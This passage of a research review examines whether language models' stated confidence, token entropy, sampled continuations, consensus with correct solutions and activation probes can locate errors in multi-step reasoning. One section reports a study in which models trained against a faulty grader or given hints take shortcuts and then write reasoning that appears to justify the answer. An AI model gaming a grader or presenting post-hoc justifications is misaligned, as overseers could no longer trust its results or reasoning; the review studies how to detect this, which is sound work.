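A model that detected its mistake would give low percentages for everything except the step confidence for step 2. The percentages above are invented, but they are typical of what Theron's models output after real errors.

### Confidence at the first error

Theron tested four open models with between 7 and 14.7 billion parameters on school arithmetic and medium-difficulty competition problems. Each model tried every problem eight times, for 15,200 attempts in total. Theron kept only correctly formatted attempts at problems that the model solved between 15% and 85% of the time, so that the errors were ones the model could avoid. Claude Opus 5.5, which saw a reference solution but not the models' stated confidence, then found a first error in 2,017 of the 3,873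 remaining attempts. Theron told it not to count a step that reasons correctly from an earlier wrong result. It chose the same step as the human experts in 85 of 100 faulty solutions from *ProcessBench*.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains with a first error | 489 | 701 | 761 | 66 |
| Step confidence at the error | 95.3% | 97.6% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| On-track confidence at the error | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
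| Average on-track confidence in error-free chains | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| On-track confidence drops 10 points or more at the error | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Same drop at a comparable correct step | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| AUROC of on-track confidence, within step position | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| AUROC of the step number alone | 0.692 | 0.708 | 0.739 | 0.706 |

The models stated almost the same percentages for wrong steps as for correct ones, and Phi-4 stated 100% nearly every time, so a threshold could not separate the two groups. High percentages would not have mattered if they had been reliably a little lower for wrong steps, because a threshold of 97%, say, could then have worked.

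Large drops in Llama's confidence were about twice as common at errors as at correct steps, but this difference is too small to be useful. If 5% of steps are first errors, only about one in ten large drops would mark one, and more than 90% of first errors would occur without a large drop. Misplaced labels can't explain the high confidence at errors, because average on-track confidence was also at least 94.8% one step before and one step after the labeled error.

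Theron's figures show that stated confidence rarely singles out the step where a solvable problem goes wrong, as an early warning must. Stated confidence might still reflect how hard a problem is, but these figures are a poor test of that because Theron kept only problems that a model sometimes solved, which removed much of the difference between easy and hard problems.

### Step number as a baseline

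To calculate AUROC, Theron labeled every step from the first error onward as off track. Off-track steps therefore tend to come late, and a detector that only counts steps can get a fairly high AUROC. For example, if one four-step chain goes wrong at step 3 and another has no errors, steps 3 and 4 of the first chain are off track and the other six steps are on track. There are twelve ways to pair an off-track step with an on-track one. If the suspicion score is just the step number, the off-track step scores higher in nine of these pairs and ties in two, for an AUROC of 0.83.

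On the real chains, step number alone scored between 0.69 and 0.74, far above stated confidence. A score that only drifts downward as a solution gets longer would therefore appear to detect errors. Any detector tested on labels like these has to beat the step-number baseline before its result can be evidence that it responds to the content of the steps.

To control for position, Theron compared steps only with others at the same position, where step number alone gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. This lowered Llama's AUROC from 0.600 to 0.561, so part of its apparent success came from position. It raised Qwen's from 0.508 to 0.537, because Qwen's confidence tended to rise slightly along a chain, which had hidden a weak signal.

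These labels suit on-track confidence better than step confidence, because a model loses credit for giving high step confidence to a valid step that inherits an error. Step confidence had an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.552 among steps at the same position, but the fairer test is step confidence at the first error, which averaged at least 95.3% in every model.

### Doubt that doesn't accumulate

The models' on-track confidence was nearly the same as their step confidence, although the chain rule implies that it should fall as uncertain steps add up. At the first error, the average gap between the two numbers was less than half a percentage point in every model. Qwen's on-track confidence was 9.2 points higher than the product of its step confidences. For the other three models, this difference was less than 2 points, but mainly because their step confidences were so close to 100% that multiplying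 them changed little.

Theron also tested for a "confidence ratchet", in which a model's confidence drops briefly at an error, then recovers unusually fast as the model builds on the mistake. If on-track confidence falls from 95% to 75% and then rises to 90%, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points it lost, or 75%. A ratchet would make this share larger after errors than after similar drops in error-free chains.

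Across 117 drops in stated confidence of at least 10 points, the share later recovered was 7 percentage points smaller after errors, with a 95% confidence interval from 26 points smaller to 12 points larger. Llama supplied 88 of the drops, so this result is mostly about one model. The other three models expressed doubt so rarely that there were few drops to reverse.

Theron suggests three possible reasons for the failure: the model may be committed to a step once it has written it, it may be unable to check the step, or it may have internal doubts that the percentages don't convey. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these reasons, but it does show that the models could respond to low percentages, since they corrected more errors when Theron inserted such percentages into their text.

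### Better results in conversations and factual questions

Two studies from 2025 that seem more encouraging got their best results with measures other than stated confidence. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) compared one confidence score for a whole response with a separate score for each step. On CoQA, a collection of conversations about short passages, scoring each step raised AUROC from 0.523 to 0.849 for self-certainty, which is calculated from token probabilities, but only from 0.502 to 0.624 for stated confidence. On GSM8K, the AUROC of stated confidence fell slightly, from 0.556 to 0.546.

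A "step" in CoQA is the answer to one question in a conversation, and conversations average 13.5 questions. Later questions often refer to earlier ones, but the passage supplies the evidence for each answer, so an early mistake affects later answers less than it would in a calculation. The model answered 81.2% of questions correctly but got every answer right in only 16.1% of conversations. A single confidence score for a whole conversation has to cover all of its answers, which helps explain why separate scores worked better.

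The GSM8K results resemble Theron's. Stated step confidence let Mavi and colleagues catch at most 10% of the errors without flagging everything. The model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning in 60 of 879 test cases, and its step confidence revealed none of them. Mavi and colleagues had trained the model further on these tasks, which may have made it worse at rating itself.

In *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*, Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025) asked models for their confidence in single facts. The models answered questions that required two or three facts, writing each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In the paper's illustration, the question is whether Quentin Tarantino or Akira Kurosawa was first to direct an Academy Award winner. The model dates Kurosawa's first award to 1980 instead of 1951, but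 still gives the right answer because Tarantino's came in 1994. Its confidence is 0.9 in the Tarantino fact and 0.3 in the Kurosawa fact, so the lower score helps locate an error that checking only the final answer would miss.

The study's best method for finding right answers with faulty evidence generated ten responses and counted how often each fact appeared, which gave an AUROC of 0.84. Stated confidence reached an AUROC of only 0.62 to 0.73 on Japanese questions and 0.65 to 0.69 on English ones. Verbal ratings, such as "almost certain", did worse than percentages for all four models on the Japanese questions. Rating the facts also made confidence in the answers better calibrated. For Llama-4-Maverick, the calibration error of answer confidence fell from 0.326 to 0.240, with almost no change in accuracy.

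Phi-4 had an AUROC of 0.62 in this study and 0.50 in Theron's. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Ishii and colleagues used the lowest fact score to judge a whole answer, while Theron judged single steps. Ishii and colleagues also included three worked examples in their prompt, and Theron included none. The difference in task may matter most. A model can do fairly well on facts by giving low confidence to obscure topics, but there is no similar cue for a slip in an ordinary multiplication.

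### Confidence during long agent runs

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked agents for a confidence score at every step while they searched the web to answer difficult questions. The five open models, with between 27 billion and 1 trillion parameters, were much larger than Theron's. At the end of a run, stated confidence predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, the AUROC was no higher than 0.60. The agents were 77% confident on average at that point, though only 31% of the runs succeeded. Flagging runs with a halfway confidence below 80% gave a precision of 68%, hardly better than the 62% from flagging every run.

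Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different clues, then rose to 95% when it found the right person. The low early confidence may have been accurate about those searches, but it predicted the outcome poorly.

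Li and colleagues measured whether confidence predicted the outcome of the whole run. An agent can recover from a bad step, so the low halfway AUROC doesn't prove that agents rate their individual steps badly. They also found that confidence became more closely related to success after an agent's last change of direction. This fits their explanation, but the last change often comes late in a run, when confidence would probably be more informative anyway.

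Confidence stated early was more informative on coding tasks, where its AUROC at the halfway point was 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. Agents changed direction less often on these tasks, possibly because commands alter files and so limit what the agent can do next. Their early confidence was therefore more likely to be about the approach they eventually followed.

### Rating a step while writing or afterwards

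A model that has just written a step may judge it poorly, so asking for its confidence in a separate request might work better. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) includes one such prompt, which shows the model its own partial reasoning and asks for the probability that it will lead to a conclusion that passes a strict check, with 0% reserved for reasoning that contains a fatal flaw. Theron didn't try a separate request, and results from other studies conflict on whether it helps.

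On GSM8K, Mavi and colleagues got better results when the steps were rated afterwards. Ratings from the original model, without the extra training on the task, had an AUROC of 0.676, compared with 0.546 for the confidence the trained model stated as it worked. On CoQA, the separate ratings did slightly worse, at 0.613 against 0.624. The two methods differ in both timing and the model's training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

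Ishii and colleagues found the opposite in a preliminary test with 120 questions. They kept only the stated facts with the highest confidence and averaged their accuracy over different cutoffs. The average was 0.731 when the model wrote its confidence along with the facts and 0.672 when it gave its confidence in a separate message. The gap was larger for final answers, at 0.848 against 0.722.

For agents, the timing of the confidence statement made little difference to the overall pattern. Li and colleagues compared confidence given just before an action, alongside it, and in response to a separate request after each step. All three were weak early and much stronger at the end. Rechecking a step may help most in mathematics, where the model can repeat a calculation, because rereading a claim about an award gives it no new evidence.

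### Training models to state their confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a right answer and gives a model no reason to admit doubt. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also rewards accurate confidence. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the confidence that the model states, the reward is

R = z − (z − p)²

If a model states confidence p and its chance of being right is q, its average reward is 2pq − p². This is highest when p = q, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right. For example, if that chance is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20.

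*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) extended this reward by having the model state one confidence for its reasoning as a whole and another for its answer. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B's answer confidence had a calibration error of 0.18, compared with 0.40 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and its AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.60. Qwen3-8B's AUROC rose more, from 0.66 to 0.83. On unfamiliar types of question, the two models' AUROCs reached only 0.54 and 0.69. Training can thus make stated confidence better calibrated without making it much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

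The method is meant to make confidence in the answer depend on sound reasoning, but its reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is correct. When the answer is right, the model gets the highest reward by stating 100% confidence in both the reasoning and the answer, even if two errors in the reasoning canceled out.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to step confidence by training a 4-billion-parameter model to rate each claim in its final solution. They excluded the chain of thought because confidence is ambiguous there. For example, a step that correctly identifies an earlier mistake may deserve high confidence but lower confidence in the solution. On hard mathematics problems, removing claims rated below a cutoff improved the ratio of correct to incorrect claims by about 20%, averaged over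 cutoffs. The gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model without this training, was about 2%. The training used only the correctness of final answers, so the model got no direct feedback on which claims were false.

### Whether a model's wording matches its internal confidence

Most reasoning models don't print percentages, but their text is full of phrases such as "clearly" and "maybe". *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* tests whether this wording reflects the model's internal confidence. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how decisive each step sounded on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers compared this rating, D, with an estimate of internal confidence, C:

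faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|

They estimated internal confidence, C, in three ways: from the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, from the Recurrent Confidence Chain, and by generating ten alternative continuations and counting how many agreed with the step. Across steps, the correlation between wording and internal confidence was moderate at best and depended heavily on the estimate used. It was 0.45 for the first, 0.21 for the second and 0.16 for the third.

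Training on reasoning made models' wording less decisive without lowering their internal confidence. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Llama-3.1-8B's wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after it was trained on long reasoning traces. The model had learned to write more hesitations and corrections, but its internal confidence rose slightly under both estimates used for this comparison. Prompting models to express their uncertainty accurately barely changed average faithfulness.

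Faithfulness also doesn't measure correctness. If a model's internal confidence in a false step is complete and its wording is decisive, the wording is perfectly faithful but gives no warning of the error. The formula also gives a perfect score of 1 to a model whose wording always conveys 95% confidence and whose internal confidence is always 95%, although neither varies between steps. The correlations are therefore more informative than the faithfulness scores for finding doubtful steps from wording.

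### Frontier models of 2026

No one appears to have published a test of the confidence that the leading closed models of 2026 state at each step. The nearest evidence on recent models comes from Li and colleagues, who tested open models, including the 1-trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, but they predicted which runs would fail instead of locating the wrong steps.

Tests of confidence in final answers give mixed results. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. In one condition, 123 answers in that range averaged 98.5% confidence, but 83% were right. Claude Fable 5 spread its answers over a wider range.

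*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better when models had to identify the author of a text. Gemini 4 Carbon was right 16.7% of the time, and its average confidence was 23%. Of the answers it gave at least 25% confidence, 53% were right, which implies that about 2% of the rest were. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tended to understate their confidence, and fewer than 0.5% of their answers were both wrong and given a confidence of 80% or more.

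Some frontier models can therefore predict fairly well when they are likely to be guessing. This ability may not extend to steps in a calculation, for the same reason that Phi-4 did better on facts than on mathematics. An unfamiliar author's name gives a model reason for doubt before it answers, whereas a model that writes 12 × 15 = 170 has to detect a mistake in a kind of calculation it normally gets right.

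## Tests of confidence computed from token probabilities and repeated samples

A model may report 98% confidence after every step even if it was close to writing something else at some steps. Researchers can check for this without relying on the model's stated confidence, either by examining its token probabilities or by running it many times and measuring how much the results vary.

### Entropy and log-probability of a step

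Before each token, a model assigns a probability p(v) to every token v it could write. The entropy of that distribution is

H = −Σ p(v) × ln p(v)

It is zero if a single token has all the probability, and 0.69 if two tokens have half each. Averaging H over the tokens in a step gives the step's average token entropy. The average log-probability uses only the n tokens that the model actually wrote:

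average log-probability = (1/n) × Σ ln p(token written)

Suppose a model writes "So 12 × 15 = 170", with each number and symbol as one token.

| Token | Model's probabilities | Entropy | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| So | "So" 40%, "Then" 30%, "First" 30% | 1.09 | −0.92 |
| 12, ×, 15, = | 99% each, with one alternative at 1% | 0.06 each | −0.01 each |
| 170 | "170" 90%, "180" 10% | 0.33 | −0.11 |
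| Average of six tokens | | 0.27 | −0.18 |

Two thirds of the entropy comes from the choice of "So", which doesn't affect the arithmetic. The false number adds little because the model gives it a high probability. *ARES* (2025) also points out that entropy depends on the distribution, not on which token is drawn from it. If the model had drawn "180", the average entropy would be the same, but the average log-probability would drop to −0.54, so the correct step would look less certain than the false one.

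Both scores therefore mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about content, and a fluent but false step can get a score that indicates high confidence. Liu and colleagues give the example of a step that repeats a common misconception.

Averaging can also hide uncertainty about a single important token. If two numbers are equally likely at one token in a 50-token step and the model is certain of every other token, the average entropy is only 0.014. *GUT* (2026) therefore averages over short windows of tokens and gives special attention to certain positions, since earlier work had found a step's first and last tokens especially informative. Software often returns probabilities for only the most likely tokens. *InfoDensity* (2026) computes entropy from the top 20, which is a close approximation when the model is confident.

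Liu and colleagues tested average entropy and average log-probability as error detectors on three open models and three problem sets: GSM8K, MATH and MoreHopQA, whose questions require several linked facts. GPT-4o, which was given the right answers, labeled each step right or wrong. The AUROC of average entropy ranged from 0.41 to 0.61. That of average log-probability was below 0.5 in eight of the nine combinations of model and problem set, and 0.25 in one of them. In those eight, wrong steps usually had higher probabilities than right ones, possibly because their wording was more predictable.

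### Scoring only the tokens that carry results

Razghandi, Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *CER*, reduced the influence of wording by scoring only intermediate results, meaning numbers in mathematics and names in factual questions. A result's confidence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a number written as two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.72. For a chain with results c₁ to cₙ,

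chain confidence = (1 × c₁ + 2 × c₂ + … + n × cₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The method samples ten chains, adds up the confidence of the chains that reach each answer, and picks the answer with the highest total. Self-consistency, the standard alternative, gives every chain one vote.

On three sets of mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 72.1% accuracy with this method, 69.4% with self-consistency, and at most 68.0% with scores that used all the tokens in a chain. For OLMo-2-7B, the corresponding figures were 65.1%, 59.8% and 58.2%. The gain over self-consistency almost disappeared for a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which got 90.2% on GSM8K with this method and 89.8% with self-consistency, a difference of two questions out of 500.

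Using every intermediate result worked better than using only the last one, so the earlier probabilities carry information about whether the answer is right. But Razghandi and colleagues tested how well the scores can be used to choose between finished chains, not whether a low score marks a wrong step. Their method is also poorly suited to flagging early errors because it gives later results more weight. If the model gives 170 a probability of 0.60 and the two later results 0.99 each, the chain still scores 0.925, and in a ten-step chain the first result has less than 2% of the weight. Using the lowest probability as the chain's score gave similar accuracy and would keep an early low value visible. Neither method helps if a model misreads the problem and then does easy arithmetic with confidence.

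### Whether entropy stays high after an error

Zhu and colleagues found that entropy spikes where reasoning first goes wrong, and that invalid segments in general have higher average entropy than valid ones. The second finding seems to conflict with Chakrabarti's finding that entropy falls back within about one token of the start of a false claim. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that entropy fell at similar rates over the course of correct and incorrect solutions.

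| Source | Models | Text | Unit | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Distilled DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | Long reasoning on contest mathematics | Segment average | Higher in segments that introduce an error |
| Chakrabarti | Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | Factual writing | Single token | High at the start of a false claim, then close to normal |
| *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-14B-Base | Contest mathematics | Trend over the steps of a solution | Similar decline in correct and incorrect solutions |

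Part of the conflict comes from how the segments were labeled. Zhu and colleagues labeled a segment invalid only if it introduced an error, so each later invalid segment contains a new mistake and may have its own brief rise in entropy. Their result is therefore compatible with entropy falling soon after each error.

Averaging entropy over a segment can also hide a spike at a single token. In Chakrabarti's data for Qwen3-8B, entropy rose by about 0.8 at the first token of a false claim. In a 40-token segment, that jump alone would raise the average by only 0.02. A clear spike in a segment's average probably requires high entropy at many tokens, as when a reasoning model compares several approaches. Biographies contain little text of that kind.

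Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that entropy can help locate errors in a small model's long reasoning, and their correction method, GUARD, intervenes when entropy spikes. The results don't establish how often a spike would be a false alarm. The entropies of invalid segments had a long upper tail, which raises the average even if many of these segments have ordinary entropy. A difficult step that the model gets right may also cause a spike. Entropy declined similarly in correct and incorrect solutions, so falling entropy doesn't indicate that a solution is going well.

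Liu and colleagues' test is closest to the practical question. When they counted only the first error in each chain on MoreHopQA, average entropy had AUROCs of 0.56, 0.60 and 0.68 for the three models. These scores are better than guessing, but too low for entropy to be used alone.

### Confidence in the eventual answer

Token entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, which can be low even when the model's final answer is still uncertain. Forcing the model to answer early, as in *STEP*, measures confidence in the answer itself. In *Chain-of-Probe*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) did this after every sentence with seven open models on multiple-choice questions. They removed the forced answer before letting the model continue, so each check used only a few tokens.

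On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, several models favored the same answer throughout their reasoning, starting before the first sentence, in nearly half of cases. Accuracy in those cases was generally over 20 percentage points higher than in the rest, mainly because models settle on answers to easy questions immediately. In individual cases that Wang and colleagues examined, confidence in the final answer fell sharply when a sentence contradicted that answer.

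GPT-4 found errors in the reasoning behind about 20% of the models' right answers on a set of school science questions. To filter out these flawed chains of reasoning, Wang and colleagues trained a decision tree on 200 responses, using each response's highest confidence, lowest confidence and largest drop in confidence. GPT-4 rated 88% of the chains the tree accepted as sound, and the tree accepted 70% of all sound chains. Sampling until the tree accepted a response raised the share of fully sound chains from 62.0% to 75.5% and took about four samples per question. But the tree also accepted 109 flawed chains from Llama-2-7B. In 89.9% of these, the model had favored one answer throughout, so there was no change in confidence for the tree to detect.

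Two studies from 2026 treat early confidence as a warning sign. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) stopped two 32-billion-parameter models at 11 evenly spaced points, from 0% to 100% of each reasoning chain. At each point they sampled several immediate answers and recorded the share that matched the full chain's answer. They calculated the Spearman correlation between this share and the position in the chain. The correlation is 1 if confidence rises at every checkpoint and near 0 if there is no consistent trend. They called a chain prematurely confident if the correlation was below 0.4. Another model, o3-mini, checked every statement for flaws such as contradictions and unsupported claims.

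| Problem set | Flaws per chain: premature | Flaws per chain: gradual | Chains with a flaw: premature | Chains with a flaw: gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 40.0% | 16.2% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 2.78 | 2.50 | 91.5% | 81.9% |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 | about 94% | about 94% |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.14 | 1.05 | 66.1% | 63.3% |

Premature confidence strongly predicts flawed reasoning only on CSQA, though Gai and colleagues make the claim more generally. On MuSR, knowing that a chain was prematurely confident would hardly change an estimate of whether it has a flaw. On CSQA, the association holds even among chains with right answers. With a slightly higher cutoff of 0.5, 12.5% of the prematurely confident ones had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others.

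The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it. One CSQA example asked what a man would not like. The model wrote that he would probably like option D, which argues against D, but then answered A. From the first part of the chain onward, at least 92% of the sampled answers were A. The contradiction is consistent with the model having fixed its answer in advance. However, the correlation measures whether confidence rises, not how high it is, so a chain whose confidence fluctuates around 50% could also count as premature.

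A training experiment gives some evidence that committing to an answer early contributes to flawed reasoning. Gai and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle with a reward that favored confidence in the right answer late in the chain over confidence early on. On a hard version of the puzzle, accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 19.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and the share of right answers with flawed reasoning was 9.2% instead of 23.5%. The reward also gave wrong chains credit for getting close to the right answer, but accuracy still improved by 24 points when only chains with right answers received the reward.

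*When Confidence Rises Too Early* looked for shortcuts, in which a model uses a hint or a loophole and then writes reasoning that appears to justify the answer. In one setting, the prompt attributed an answer to a Stanford professor. In another, the question's index number was the answer, and the researchers trained a model until it exploited this. In a third, they trained a model with a faulty grader that accepted any multiple of 5. The researchers counted a chain of reasoning as a shortcut if its answer passed only with the hint or loophole in place.

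After each step, the method makes the model start its answer and computes the entropy of the answer's first token. Low entropy means the model has largely settled on an answer. The suspicion score is the area under the resulting confidence curve, which is large when confidence is high from the start. For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.78 with the professor's hint, 0.87 with the index number and above 0.9 with the faulty grader. On code it was lower, between 0.64 and 0.77, possibly because answers are longer there and a single token is less informative. Sampling eight answers at every step gave similar results on mathematics, but took 3.8 seconds per question instead of 0.35.

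Asking for a judgment worked less well. The researchers asked the model whether its answer would pass the grader and used the probability of "pass" as its confidence. The AUROC was below 0.5 in all three mathematics settings, so the model's confidence tended to be lower when it was taking a shortcut. GPT-4o, which judged only the written reasoning, also did worse than the entropy method. In Liu and colleagues' tests, asking the model whether a single step was true gave an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.53.

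These results concern answers that a model reaches too soon, which is a different problem from an accidental error. In the pencil solution, the model may have no firm answer at the start. After it writes 12 × 15 = 170, its confidence in the answer 28 will rise with each step, as it would in sound reasoning, so a detector that looks for early confidence would pass the solution.

The methods also differ in whether they can give a warning before the chain ends. Chain-of-Probe and Gai and colleagues track confidence in the model's final answer, which is unknown until then. The entropy of an early answer can be measured immediately, but low entropy is also normal on easy questions.

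### Completing the chain many times from each step

A forced answer measures what the model can conclude right now. To measure what it can still achieve, one lets it finish its reasoning many times from the same point, in what researchers call rollouts. If n continuations start after step t, the score is

V(t) = (continuations that reach the right answer) / n

Suppose 9 of 10 continuations sampled from the start of the pencil problem reach 30, but only 1 of 10 does when sampled after "12 × 15 = 170", and none do after "170 − 30 = 140". The large drop at step 1 marks the first error. The next step changes the rate little because it only carries the wrong value forward.

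V(t) measures how likely the model is to reach a correct answer from a prefix, so it can disagree with a label of whether the step itself is correct. It does not drop after a false statement that the model nearly always corrects, but it can drop sharply after a true statement that leads into an unworkable method. Rollouts are therefore better suited to finding errors that affect the outcome than to finding every false claim.

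Estimates from sampled continuations are also noisy and take a lot of compute. If the true success rate falls from 75% to 50%, eight continuations from each point will differ by two successes on average, only about one standard error. Halving the standard error of the estimated success rates takes four times as many continuations. For a 20-step solution, eight continuations from every step take about as much compute as 80 full solutions, since the average continuation is half a solution long.

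Computing the score also requires knowing the correct answer. Without it, one can count how often the continuations agree, as Zhao did, but then a mistake the model makes every time scores as high confidence. Zhu and colleagues avoided most of the computation by sampling only from the point just before each labeled error, but a monitor can't do this because it hasn't yet located the error.

### Comparing steps with correct solutions

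Stepwise Confidence Attribution, the method of Liu and colleagues, compares each step with the steps of other solutions to the same problem. It samples 20 solutions, keeps those with the right final answer and checks how well the step matches each of them:

confidence in step = average over correct solutions of Agg{similarity(step, s) : s in that solution}

Agg is either the highest similarity or the mean. No token probabilities are necessary, so the method also works with closed models. Suppose there are three correct solutions to the pencil problem. Solutions A and B go through 180, 150 and 30. Solution C divides first, so that 180 / 5 = 36, 30 / 5 = 6 and 36 − 6 = 30. With the highest similarity as Agg, the scores might be as follows:

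| Step | Best match in A | Best match in B | Best match in C | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 15 = 170 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 170 − 30 = 140 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 180 − 30 = 150 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 180 / 5 = 36 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Unlike token probability, this score stays low for the inherited error in the second row, because 140 appears in no correct solution. The step in the last row is correct but scores poorly because it takes an unusual route.

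The similarity measure strongly affects the results. Liu and colleagues compared the two texts using numerical representations and, separately, a model that judges whether one text implies the other. On GSM8K, taking the highest similarity gave an AUROC of 0.35 to 0.53 with numerical representations and 0.66 to 0.75 with the implication model. A likely reason is that "12 × 15 = 170" and "12 × 15 = 180" are nearly identical as text but can't both be true.

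The graph version takes account of how steps depend on each other. Each intermediate result is a node, and the operation or sub-question that produces it is an edge. An algorithm finds the largest structure that a solution shares with each correct one. A step's target value, m, is the share of correct solutions in which it belongs to that common structure. A small neural network then learns to predict a confidence p for each step by minimizing

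loss = H(p) + λ × CE(p, m)

The cross-entropy term, CE, pulls p toward m, the entropy term pushes p toward 0 or 1, and λ sets their relative weight. After training on 2,000 solutions, the network can score a new solution without correct solutions to compare it with.

The table gives the range of AUROC across the three models. The simple version uses the highest similarity from the implication model. The last column counts only the first error in each chain, so the easier later errors don't dominate the result.

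| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MoreHopQA | MoreHopQA, first errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.41–0.52 | 0.51–0.52 | 0.55–0.61 | 0.56–0.68 |
| Simple version | 0.66–0.75 | 0.52–0.60 | 0.49–0.67 | 0.54–0.71 |
| Graph version | 0.69–0.79 | 0.58–0.69 | 0.65–0.81 | 0.62–0.79 |

The graph version was the best method overall, but it did not lead in every test. For first errors by Phi-4-Reasoning, it tied with average entropy at an AUROC of 0.684. On PRM800K, a collection of GPT-4 solutions in ordinary prose with human labels for each step, it reached only 0.66, while the simple version with mean similarity reached 0.82. The prose contained no explicit graph, so the researchers had to link the sentences in sequence.

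Liu and colleagues also checked the graph version by hand on 50 wrong solutions from each of two models. In 80% of the solutions by a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and 60% of those by Phi-4-Reasoning, the lowest-scoring step was the one a human had identified as the error. All the solutions were wrong, so the check doesn't measure false alarms.

In a separate analysis, between 15% and 22% of the lowest-scoring fifth of steps were actually correct. That share was low partly because errors were common. Judging by the accuracies of the near-random methods in the same tests, between a quarter and a half of all steps were wrong. If 40% were wrong and 18% of the lowest-scoring fifth were correct, flagging that fifth would catch 41% of the wrong steps and flag 6% of the correct ones. At the same rates, if only 5% of steps were wrong, about 26% of the flagged steps would be errors.

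Most of the computation goes into generating 20 solutions per problem. On MoreHopQA, the graph version's AUROC for Phi-4-Reasoning was 0.60 with five solutions and 0.66 with 20, and barely rose with more. Finding common structures directly took 19 hours on the GSM8K test, while the trained network took about three minutes and gave slightly better results. Liu and colleagues also found that showing a model its low-confidence steps helps it correct wrong answers.

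The method's main limitation is that it needs final-answer labels to build the consensus. The simple version needs correct solutions to the same problem the model is working on, so it can be used to diagnose failures on a benchmark, where the answers are known, but not to monitor new problems. The graph version needs labels only for its training data, though Liu and colleagues tested it only on finished solutions.

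Majority vote can replace the labels if the model is usually right. On MoreHopQA, using majority vote hardly changed the graph version's AUROC for Phi-4-Reasoning, whose majority-vote solutions overlapped with the correct ones by about 80%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap was about 28% and the AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.57. If most of a model's solutions contain 12 × 15 = 170, that step becomes the consensus, and the method gives a low score to a solution with the correct value, 180.

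## Tests of probes that read a model's internal activations

An activation is a number that a network computes on the way to its output. Llama-3.1-8B passes each token through 32 layers, and each layer produces a list of 4,096 activations for that token. These lists can hold information that does not appear in the model's text or token probabilities.

To look for such information, researchers train a probe. They run the model on solutions whose steps are already labeled right or wrong, and condense the activations in each step into one list of numbers, h. A small classifier then learns a weight for each number. In the simplest version,

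P(step is wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w · h is the weighted sum and b is a constant. Suppose there are only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, and b is −1. A step with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 gets a probability of 82%, and a step with 0.5 and 1.0 gets 27%. The language model itself doesn't change. A high score means that the activations resemble those of steps labeled wrong, but it doesn't explain the resemblance.

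### Reading one step at a time

A common way to represent a chain of reasoning is to average the activations of all its tokens so far. New steps affect this average less as the chain grows. If all steps are equally long, the second makes up half of the average when it is added and the twentieth only 5%, so an error in the twentieth hardly changes it.

Lu and colleagues therefore average only within the current step. They give later tokens more weight because a later token can carry information from everything before it. In a step of L tokens, token j gets a weight proportional to exp((j − 1)/(L − 1)), so the last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong steps.

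| Model | Average over all tokens so far | Weighted average within the step |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.878 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.810 | 0.867 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1, 8B | 0.904 | 0.933 |

The exact weighting seems to matter less than the restriction to one step. For Llama, using only the last token of each step still gave 0.855.

Lu and colleagues also trained a classifier on 32 statistics of each step's token probabilities, such as the lowest value and the largest drop. Its AUROC on the same Llama steps was 0.747. The activations therefore contain useful information that these statistics lack.

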